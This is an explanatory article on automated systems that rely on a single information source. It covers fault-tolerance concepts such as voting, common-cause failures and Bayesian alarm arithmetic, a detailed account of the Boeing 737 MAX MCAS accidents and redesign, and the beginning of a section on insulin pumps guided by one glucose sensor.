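# AI and automated systems that rely on a single source of information

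## What it means to depend on one source

An automated system acts on what it can measure, look up or read. An autopilot uses measurements of air pressure and the angle of the airflow. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, uses a prompt and sometimes documents fetched by a search. A channel is any route by which a system gets information about its surroundings. A system has single-source dependence when one channel determines what it does, even if it has other channels. Such a system may work well for years. Its weakness appears when the channel delivers a false value, because the system doesn't check that value against anything else.

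Fixed control programs, which follow rules that engineers wrote, can depend on a single source of information, and so can learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from two older fields. Fault-tolerant computing studies how to keep computers working while some parts are broken, and reliability engineering estimates how often equipment fails.

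*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. Dependence can range from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative. A designer who judges B not good enough for A's purposes can improve B, reduce A's dependence on it, or give A a way to tolerate B's failures.

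### Four forms of dependence

In the plainest form, only one source exists. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), gives a small control loop that fits the description. One process reads a sensor at intervals and passes the value to a second program. That program computes a new setting from the previous setting and the sensor value, then sends the result to an actuator, the part that moves something. If q is the setting, s the sensor value and F the control function, each step is

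q ← F(q, s)

The program's only outside information is the sensor reading s. If s is wrong, F produces a wrong setting q by the same steps it would use to produce a right one. Because the program stores q and reuses it, the error can also persist after the sensor recovers, depending on how F uses old settings.

Other systems have several sources but read only one, as the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software did when it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. The unused sources may appear on a display or in a maintenance log, but they do not affect what the system does.

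A system can also depend on one source while reading several, if it lets one outweigh the rest. Some of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, gave more weight to a false statement that they had no internet access than to other evidence. Or suppose a program estimates a temperature as a weighted average of two thermometer readings, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the first thermometer reads 10 degrees too high and the second is exact, the estimate is 9.5 degrees too high.

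In the last form, which is harder to see from outside, the system reads several sources and weighs them fairly, but they share an origin. Five websites that reprint one agency's report are one source for the facts in it. The same thing can happen inside a machine if engineers duplicate the computers but not the input. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) points out that any single input datum comes from a single physical component, such as one radar site in a missile defence system. Several computers that process the radar's output can compensate for a broken one, but if the radar is wrong, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

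The repair depends on which form of dependence a system has. A system with only one sensor needs a second, but if a second is already installed and unread, it only needs to be connected. If one source has too much weight, adding more sources may change very little until the weighting is changed. If the sources share an origin, it helps to add one that gets its information another way.

### A strange world or a faulty channel

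If a greenhouse controller's only thermometer reads 2 °C on a July afternoon, either the greenhouse is that cold or the thermometer is broken. Both would produce the same reading, so the controller cannot use it to tell which is true. Taking another reading does not help much, since a thermometer stuck at 2 °C will show 2 °C again.

When a greenhouse's only thermometer gives a very low reading in July, a controller needs something besides that reading to determine whether the air is cold or the thermometer has failed. It can use prior expectation, comparing how often greenhouses get that cold in July with how often thermometers fail in that way. It can also use a model-based check, which compares the reading with what other measurements or known dynamics imply it should be. Air in a greenhouse does not lose 20 degrees in a minute, so a controller that stores the last few readings and a limit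 on the rate of change can reject a sudden drop, even though all its data came from one thermometer.

A check for sudden changes will miss a thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree a day. The check also relies on someone's judgment of what is normal, so it can reject a true reading in abnormal conditions, when the controller most needs it. A tighter limit catches more faults but also rejects more accurate but unusual readings. Checking against a different measurement, such as the power the heater is drawing, avoids some of these problems, but the system then no longer depends on a single source.

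### Why a plausible wrong reading is worse than a missing one

Channels also fail by going silent. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures, in which the information delivered is wrong, from silent failures, in which nothing arrives. They also distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A wrong reading that looks valid is an unsignalled content failure.

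A missing reading is easier to handle than a wrong one because a program can test for it. The usual test is a time-out, in which the program treats the source as failed if no value has arrived by a set moment. Lamport, Shostak and Pease note that a time-out works only if messages have a known maximum delay and the clocks of sender and receiver stay close together. Engineers can usually arrange both. No comparable test exists for a wrong value that arrives on time, in the right format and within the normal range.

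Schneider compares how many copies a service running on several computers needs to survive two kinds of failure. When a fail-stop component fails, it enters a state that others can detect and then stops. A Byzantine component may do anything after a fault, including giving wrong answers in concert with other faulty components. Surviving t fail-stop faults takes t + 1 copies, since any copy still running gives correct output. Surviving t Byzantine faults takes 2t + 1 copies and a majority vote. Schneider thinks assuming fail-stop faults is enough for most applications, but considers it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine faults.

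Aviation guidance makes a similar distinction for cockpit displays. *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*, a guidance article for flight crews, treats a failed screen as one of the simplest problems, because another screen will normally take over its data automatically. It describes unreliable airspeed or altitude data as more dangerous and sometimes harder to detect quickly. *SE034*, a safety enhancement for new airplane designs, asks for equipment that detects and removes invalid data, such as data from an internal fault. For misleading data, such as data from a faulty external sensor, it asks for this only "to the extent feasible".

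### What a second alarm is worth

The obvious remedy for dependence on one source is redundancy, or having more than one channel for the same fact. How much redundancy helps depends strongly on whether the channels go wrong independently.

Suppose that a dangerous condition is present in one moment out of a thousand, a prior probability of 0.001. An alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous moments. It also sounds in 1% of the safe ones. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger as the share of all alarms that are true ones:

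P(danger | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.00099 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.09

If about one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm that sounds in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones will be wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sounds. Safe moments are so common that 1% of them far outnumber 99% of the dangerous ones. A system that acts on this alarm alone will mostly be responding to false alarms.

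Now add a second alarm with the same error rates, and suppose that the two err independently. In a dangerous moment both sound with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. In a safe moment both sound with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Then

P(danger | two alarms) = (0.001 × 0.9801) / (0.001 × 0.9801 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.0009801 / 0.00108 ≈ 0.91

The second alarm has turned a weak hint into a fairly strong case because two independent false alarms rarely coincide.

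That independence is often a poor assumption. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that makes several channels wrong at once. Two sensors, for example, may share a design, a power supply or a maintenance crew, or be exposed to the same ice. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on these failures and explain that they matter because they can defeat redundancy.

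The simplest standard way to put this into numbers is the beta-factor model. It splits each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike all the channels together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes peculiar to each channel. If p is the probability of a false alarm from one sensor, the probability that two sensors give a false alarm together is approximately

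P(both false) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause. The second covers coincidences, in which each sensor fails for its own reasons. When β = 0, the formula gives p², the result for independent sensors. When β = 1, it gives p, which means the second sensor does not reduce the chance of failure.

Let a tenth of false alarms strike both sensors together, so that β = 0.1. With p = 0.01,

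P(both false) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

This is nearly eleven times the figure for independent sensors, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Putting it into Bayes' rule:

P(danger | two alarms) = 0.0009801 / (0.0009801 + 0.999 × 0.001081) ≈ 0.48

When two alarms agree that there is danger, the chance that they are right is now about 48%. The calculation still assumes that the alarms miss dangerous moments independently, but the answer would round to 48% even if they always missed the same ones.

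The table gives the same results as counts over a million moments, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and adds a third sensor.

| What sounds | True cases | False cases | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two alarms, independent | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two alarms, β = 0.1 | 980 | 1,080 | 48% |
| Three alarms, independent | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Three alarms, β = 0.1 | 970 | 1,000 | 49% |

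A third independent sensor nearly removes the doubt, while a third sensor with the same shared cause moves the probability by only about one percentage point. Under the beta-factor model, shared false alarms set a floor on the remaining doubt, which can be lowered only by reducing β, not by adding similar sensors. Even a small β matters. With β = 0.01, two alarms give a probability of about 83%, compared with 91% if the sensors were independent.

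The model is crude because it treats all the sensors as alike and assumes that every shared cause affects all of them, when a real cause might affect only two out of three. β is also hard to estimate for a new system, because several channels rarely fail at once and there are few records of it happening. The 0.1 used here is only an illustration. But whatever the exact value, a calculation that leaves out the shared term will always make agreement between sources look like better evidence than it is.

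### Detecting a fault and outvoting it

When two sources disagree by more than their normal error, at least one must be wrong. A system can detect this by comparing them, without any model of the world, but the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. If one thermometer reads 2 °C and its neighbour reads 24 °C, either could equally be faulty. For this reason, sailors used to be advised to take one chronometer or three to sea, but never two.

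The advice slightly understates the value of carrying two chronometers. If they disagree, the navigator at least knows that something is wrong. Such a warning may be enough for a system that can safely stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers have to consider what it will do after two readings disagree.

A third source makes correction possible. If one of three is faulty, the two good ones agree and outvote it. In general, suppose that there are n sources and up to f of them may be faulty. In the worst case all the faulty ones give the same false value. The correct sources number at least n − f, and they win the vote only if n − f > f. Since n and f are whole numbers, that means

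n ≥ 2f + 1

Tolerating one faulty source therefore takes three, and tolerating two takes five. This is Schneider's count of 2t + 1 copies under another letter.

Physical sensors rarely give identical readings, so a vote that requires identical readings may produce no majority. A common substitute is the median, the middle value. With 2f + 1 sensors and at most f of them faulty, at least f + 1 readings are at or below the median, so at least one of those is good. Likewise, at least one good reading is at or above it. The median therefore always falls within the range of the good readings, no matter how far off the faulty ones are.

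The rule also needs a working voter. The voter can fail too, according to lecture slides from Linköping University on this kind of voting, so some designs replicate it. A faulty source may then give different values to different voters. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes how this can happen even on one shared wire, when a broken input unit sends a marginal signal that some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that without a trusted central voter it generally takes 3f + 1 processors to tolerate f faults of this kind. Until then, engineers had generally supposed that three processors could tolerate any single fault. Digital signatures, which stop a faulty processor from altering what another one sent, bring the required number back to 2f + 1.

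Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that silently corrects for a broken part, as voting can, may conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. If one of three sensors has failed, the next fault will leave the remaining two in disagreement, and no vote can settle it. Practical designs therefore usually report a faulty part as well as outvoting it.

More fundamentally, the rule counts faulty sources rather than the causes of their faults. Schneider explicitly assumes that each failure can affect at most one processor. If three identical sensors share a flaw from the same batch, f equals 3 and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Identical units are a reasonable defence against parts that wear out at random, but Avižienis and colleagues recommend guarding against design mistakes with channels that do the same job through separate designs, a practice known as design diversity.

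### Acting on weak evidence

Some protections change how a system acts without changing the number of sources. An authority limit caps how much a system may do based on one reading. A fallback is a safer mode that a system enters after its input fails a check, ranging from slightly reduced service to a controlled shutdown. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the evidence is too weak.

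Fallback and abstention both need some sign that the input is doubtful, and a plausible but wrong reading from a single source may give none. An authority limit works without such a sign. It reduces the damage from an unnoticed false reading, but it also restricts the system when the reading is true.

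## The Boeing 737 MAX and its single angle-of-attack sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Each aircraft had another angle-of-attack sensor on the right, but MCAS did not use it on either flight.

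MCAS's authority limit restricted how far each activation could move the tail surface but did not cap the total movement across repeated activations.

### What the sensor measures

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, which is the angle between the nose and the horizon. For example, an aircraft that sinks with its nose level still has a positive angle of attack. As the angle of attack increases, the wing produces more lift, until the airflow breaks away from its upper surface and the wing stalls.

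The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, is the official account of the Lion Air crash and describes the angle-of-attack sensors. A small vane on each side of the forward fuselage turns to line up with the airflow. Inside each sensor, two electrical devices called resolvers independently measure the vane's rotation. One feeds the computer that produces stall warnings. The other feeds a unit that calculates airspeed and altitude for its side of the cockpit and passes the angle on to a flight control computer. Because both resolvers measure the same vane, having two protects only against a fault in one of the resolvers, not in the vane itself.

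Besides affecting MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and it distorts the airspeed and altitude on that side's display.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, this made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), the US regulator, explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that airliners do not normally fly at these angles, but the rules still require a heavier pull there. Boeing chose to meet this requirement with software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

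The stabiliser sets the aircraft's trim, the attitude it tends to hold when nobody pushes or pulls the column. A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in units, each equal to one degree of movement. Zero is full nose-down, 4 is neutral and about 17 is full nose-up.

MCAS was a fixed control program, not a learned model. The original version worked in four steps:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, which depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
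2. It moved the stabiliser nose-down by an amount calculated from the angle and the speed.
3. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset. If the angle was still high five seconds after the reset, it started again from step 2.

When the sensor is accurate, lowering the nose reduces the angle and step 3 ends the episode. A faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so step 3 never happens and each press of the trim switches leads to another activation.

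Boeing also had to weaken an older protection to make MCAS work. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS needed to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. During that time, the pilot's pull no longer served as a second piece of evidence about which way the nose should go.

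The aircraft had two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each used the angle-of-attack reading from its own side, so a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS only on flights when the computer on its side was running it.

### From two conditions to one

In Boeing's early design, MCAS would act only if the angle of attack was high and the g-force also exceeded a set threshold, as it does in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. Separate instruments measure g-force, so a broken angle-of-attack vane alone would not have triggered MCAS in steady flight.

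Boeing later extended MCAS to slow flight. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed with almost no extra g-force, so Boeing dropped the g-force threshold that would have kept MCAS from activating. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabiliser farther, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. The first activation on flight 302 moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units in nine seconds.

Both changes made sense for the handling problem the engineers were trying to solve. But together they removed an independent source of information and increased the effect the remaining one could have.

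### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft's original left sensor had a faulty circuit that worked only above about 60 °C. The aircraft's computers detected that its signal was invalid, and the captain's display showed warning flags in place of speed and altitude. The aircraft flew several times in this state. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor with a repaired second-hand unit.

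The replacement sensor read about 21° too high. KNKT and its American partners found a way the Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, could have caused this. The shop used an angle meter with a "relative" mode, which subtracts a fixed offset from each reading. With the meter in that mode, a technician could set both of the sensor's resolvers to the same wrong zero, and the sensor would still pass its tests.

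The repair had replaced a sensor whose failure was flagged with one that gave plausible but wrong readings. Investigators fitted a deliberately biased sensor to another 737 MAX and confirmed that a proper check after installation would have caught an error of this size. The Denpasar engineer recorded no readings from his check, and the photographs he supplied as a record of it showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that he had done the test properly.

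Throughout the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the sensors differed by the same 21° and the left stick shaker ran. MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew cut electric power to the stabiliser trim with two switches beside the thrust levers. They later turned it back on, saw the automatic movements resume, and cut it again. They then trimmed by hand with a cockpit wheel until they landed. In the log, they reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the column-feel system. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector, but did not find the sensor fault.

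On flight 610 the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and warnings followed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller said 900 feet. The altitude on the controller's screen almost certainly came from the aircraft's own transponder rather than an independent source. KNKT's simulator team concluded that it was no more reliable than the cockpit displays.

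The flaps came up about two minutes after take-off. The stabiliser then moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units in roughly ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from activating, but retracted them about two and a half minutes later.

For the next five minutes the crew mostly held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. In one typical case, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units, and the captain used his trim switches to bring it back to 6.27. He countered 21 activations this way while the first officer handled the radio and worked through the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but neither pilot cut off the electric trim.

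At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer also used the trim switches, but pressed them more briefly. The table shows the trim from just after he took control, when it was at 5.4 units.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS, nose-down | First officer, nose-up | Trim afterwards | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | – | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:08 | – | 1 s | 3.5 | – |
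| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | – | 4 s | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | – | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | – | 2 s | 1.3 | – |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | – | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:46 | – | 2 s | – | – |

In these rows MCAS trimmed down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for ten. Even trimming for equal times would not have been enough to offset MCAS, because with the flaps up it moved the stabiliser at the faster of the system's two rates, while the pilots' switches moved it at the slower. The recorded values give rates of about 0.26 units a second for MCAS and 0.2 for the crew. MCAS activated for the last time at 23:31:53, and the flight data recorder stopped a second later.

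### The alert that did not appear

The 737 MAX had software that compared its two angle-of-attack sensors. It was supposed to show the message AOA DISAGREE when their readings differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. Flight 610 met that condition, but the message never appeared.

Boeing had specified that the 737 MAX would have a standard alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But the display software delivered to Boeing enabled the alert only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack gauge, an optional extra that about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, but judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

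Boeing argued that pilots fly by airspeed, attitude, altitude and thrust, and that the AOA DISAGREE alert only adds information. The alert's checklist did not ask the crew to do anything, so the alert alone might not have saved flight 610. It could have been more useful the evening before. If the Denpasar crew had seen it and written it in the log, the engineers in Jakarta would have had a reason to examine the sensor. The comparison between the sensors affected only a display, and MCAS acted on one sensor whether or not the alert worked.

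### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered 737 MAX operators to adopt a revised procedure for runaway trim, in which the stabiliser moves without a command from the pilots. The main step was to cut off the electric trim. Four months later, the crew of flight 302 took that step and still lost control.

The Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that just after lift-off the left sensor's reading dropped to 11.1°, rose to 35.7°, and then reached 74.5° within three-quarters of a second. The right sensor's reading never went above 15.3° in that period. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the false reading to an object, most likely a bird, that broke off the vane. The Ethiopian investigators instead pointed to electrical and flight-control faults in the aircraft's earlier records, which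 they said a bird could not explain.

The failed sensor's reading of 74.5° was impossible for an airliner in an ordinary climb, and it changed faster than any airliner's angle of attack can. A limit on the rate of change could have rejected it without using the right sensor. Such a model-based check would have helped less on flight 610, where the left sensor's error was a steady 21° and its false readings could stay within a plausible range. At one point it read 18° while the right sensor read −3°.

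The false angle-of-attack value spread through flight 302's systems with no limit to stop it. The left-hand computer calculated a minimum safe speed that eventually exceeded the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, and nothing flagged the contradiction. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt. It lowered the nose to reach the false minimum speed and disconnected after 32 seconds.

The flaps came up at 05:40:00 UTC and MCAS activated at once:

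- **First activation.** The stabiliser moved from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds, with the captain pulling back at about 90 pounds. He then pressed the trim switches for two seconds and recovered 0.2 units.
- **Second activation.** It began five seconds after he released the switches. This time he trimmed for nine seconds, which stopped MCAS early and brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units.
- **Third activation.** The first officer had suggested cutting off the trim, the captain had agreed, and the switches were most likely off by 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS issued another command, and the stabiliser did not move.

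The crew had now disconnected MCAS, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, down from 5.6 before the autopilot engaged. The engines were also still at take-off thrust, which made the nose-down trim harder and harder to oppose, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The speed passed 340 knots, the permitted maximum. For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled back on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and reported that it was not working.

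Shortly before 05:43:11 the crew restored electric power to the trim, then briefly pressed the trim switches twice. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it in 3.5 seconds. The recordings ended 23 seconds after the activation began, with the aircraft at about 500 knots.

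Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash of flight 302. The Ethiopian report named the repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause and listed reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. France's BEA (2023) accepted the report's analysis of MCAS but thought it had examined the crew's performance too little, especially early in the flight. The NTSB argued that enough nose-up electric trim would have kept the column forces manageable, even after the crew used the cutoff switches, according to AINonline (2022). These positions are compatible, because better use of the trim switches could well have saved the flight, but the design needed pilots to use them well while several false warnings were going off.

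### The assumptions behind the design

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. It classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". US certification rules do not let any single fault cause a catastrophic failure, but they allow one to cause a major failure if it is rare enough. Boeing's justification for using one sensor therefore depended on the "major" classification.

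The label depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the movement within seconds, hold the nose up with the column and trim away the extra force. If the trouble persisted, they could cut off the trim with a procedure they already knew. Boeing also reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would undo each before the next began. KNKT found that the software relied on the same assumption, because its five-second reset made sense only if crews always trimmed fully back to neutral.

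A little arithmetic shows what depended on that word "fully". If each activation moves the stabiliser down by d units and the crew moves it back by r, then after n activations the stabiliser is out of place by

n × (d − r)

If the pilots fully reverse the nose-down trim after each MCAS activation, the stabilizer returns to its starting position, and Boeing was right that repeated activations do no harm. If they reverse only part of it, the error grows with every cycle. On flight 302, the first activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 units nose-down, and the pilots reversed 0.2 units.

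Some of the evidence favors Boeing. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash stopped MCAS with the stabilizer trim cutout switches, as Boeing expected pilots to do. On flight 610, the captain countered MCAS's nose-down trim with a nearly equal amount of nose-up trim for five minutes. KNKT's simulator trials also found the aircraft controllable as long as the crew countered each activation with the trim switches. But when pilots in the simulator used short presses like those at the end of flight 610, they could not hold altitude with the column. One pilot who let two full activations pass without trimming called the column "too heavy".

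The reasoning failed mainly because it assumed the stabiliser movement would be the only problem pilots faced. The sensor fault that triggered MCAS also triggered the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings, so pilots had to deal with the movement while trying to make sense of the warnings. The Lion Air first officer responded to the airspeed disagreement by turning to an airspeed checklist, which was reasonable given what he could see. Pilots also knew too little about MCAS to connect the symptoms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), reports that Boeing rejected an MCAS indicator light and that references to the function disappeared from pilots' material.

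The committee also describes a simulator test during development in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. If a slow but realistic response can make a major failure catastrophic, the failure's classification depends on how slower pilots respond as well as average ones.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the original certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed less than five months apart.

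### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the flight control software. The FAA's main requirement was that safe flight after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores their input if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors differed by about 21° on one accident flight and by as much as 59° on the other, and both flights exceeded the 5.5° limit before the flaps came up.

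Two further changes deal with false readings that pass the comparison. First, MCAS can activate only once for each period of high angle of attack. Pressing the trim switches no longer resets it, and the angle has to return to a low value before MCAS can act again. Second, MCAS and the related speed-trim function stop moving the stabiliser once it reaches a limit, which leaves the pilots enough control to manage the aircraft with the column alone. The old design moved the stabiliser by a set increment from wherever it stood, so repeated commands could add up to more than the column could overcome.

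The review also found that a very unlikely fault inside one flight control computer could have moved the stabiliser without any sensor error, and safety would again have depended on the pilots reacting quickly. Boeing made the two computers check each other's trim commands and stop erroneous ones. It also made the AOA DISAGREE message work on every aircraft and added or revised eight emergency procedures. The sensor's manufacturer added an independent final check for bias to its repair manual.

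The three main changes to MCAS complement each other. Comparing the sensors catches large disagreements, but it would miss a sensor that reads 5° too high, or two sensors with the same error, such as the frozen pair that outvoted a good sensor on an Airbus A320. In those cases, the limit of one activation and the position limit still restrict the damage.

### Why two sensors can only switch MCAS off

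When the left sensor reads 74.5° and the right one 15.3°, a person can see at once which is wrong. The new comparison measures only the size of the difference, and a disagreement between two sources is not enough to identify the faulty one. MCAS therefore shuts down instead of continuing with the better sensor.

Shutting MCAS down is an acceptable fallback because the aircraft can do without it for the rest of a flight. The 737 MAX needs MCAS to meet the rules on column feel, but Boeing and the FAA tested stalls with it switched off and found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour complied. A false shutdown makes the column feel lighter, but only in conditions that most flights never enter.

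The other systems that use angle of attack are harder to switch off because pilots still need airspeed, altitude and stall warnings after a sensor fails. If the left vane broke today, the crew would be safe from repeated MCAS activations, but could still face a shaking control column and two airspeed readings that disagree.

### A calculated third value

A third reading could help decide which sensor to trust, and it does not have to come from a third vane. An aircraft already measures most of what it needs to calculate its angle of attack. With the wings level and in fairly still air,

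angle of attack ≈ pitch − climb angle

Gyroscopes supply the pitch. The climb angle comes from the vertical speed divided by the speed through the air, which gives its sine.

When the crew of Flight 302 cut off the trim, the aircraft's pitch was about 2.5° and it was climbing at 350 feet per minute. Its indicated speed was 332 knots, which at that height corresponds to a true airspeed of roughly 380 knots, or about 38,500 feet per minute. The climb angle was therefore about half a degree, and subtracting it from the pitch gives an angle of attack of about 2°. The left sensor was reading roughly 50° or more above the right one at the time, so even a rough estimate would have identified the faulty sensor.

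Airspeed errors also have little effect on the estimate. Using the false speed from the captain's display, 308 knots, changes it by less than a tenth of a degree. The estimate is less reliable in gusts, because a vertical current of air changes the true angle of attack without at first changing the pitch or the climb. It also needs corrections in steep turns. For these reasons, it is better used to decide which of two vanes is right than to replace them.

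During its own review of the 737 MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency pressed Boeing to add a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing agreed to develop one for the 737-10, the largest model in the family, and to extend it to the others. In December 2022 the US Congress required the calculated value on the whole 737 MAX fleet. Aircraft already in service must have it within three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10.

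## Insulin pumps guided by one glucose sensor

An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose with a small sensor under the skin and uses the readings to control an insulin pump. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Like MCAS before its redesign, a typical system relies on one sensor. A 737 MAX can finish its flight without MCAS, but an insulin delivery system cannot safely respond to a doubtful reading by switching off, because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin.

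### From reading to dose

The sensor sits in the fluid between the cells, not in a blood vessel. An enzyme on it reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current, which the device converts into an estimate of blood glucose. The device usually updates this estimate every five minutes.

Many systems use model predictive control. The program contains equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food, and uses them to forecast glucose over the next few hours for different doses. It picks the dose that keeps the forecast closest to a target, delivers the first few minutes' worth, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. Most of these control programs are fixed rather than learned from data, though some adjust their settings to the wearer.

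In hybrid systems, the wearer still has to request insulin for meals. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* (Nwokolo and Hovorka, 2023) describes these systems as the most advanced on the market at the time. The sensor, pump and dosing software may also come from different companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for the dosing software, which the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) describes as connecting to a glucose monitor and to a pump that can take commands from separate software. Any error in the connected sensor's readings carries over to the software.

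### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong dose

A correction factor states how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose that the factor is 50 mg/dL, the target is 120 mg/dL and nothing else is changing the wearer's glucose. The correction dose is then

dose = (reading − 120) / 50

The table shows what follows when true glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor is right, 60 too high or 60 too low.

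| Sensor | Reading (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | Glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 180 | 1.2 | 120 |
| False high | 240 | 2.4 | 60 |
| False low | 120 | 0 | 180 |

The correction factor cancels out of the result. Whatever its value, glucose ends up at

target − (reading − true glucose)

so an error of 60 mg/dL in the reading becomes an error of 60 mg/dL in the blood, in the opposite direction.

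If a sensor error persists, a pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes will bring the sensor's reading to the target, not the wearer's actual glucose. With a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too high, the display settles at 120 while the wearer's glucose settles near 60. The biased readings still fall as insulin lowers the wearer's glucose, so they look healthy, whereas the false angle-of-attack readings on the 737 MAX stayed high whatever MCAS did.

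Low glucose also usually does harm faster than high glucose. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as low (hypoglycaemia), and a severe low can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. High glucose can still become dangerous within several hours, because too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones.

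### Faults of a lone sensor

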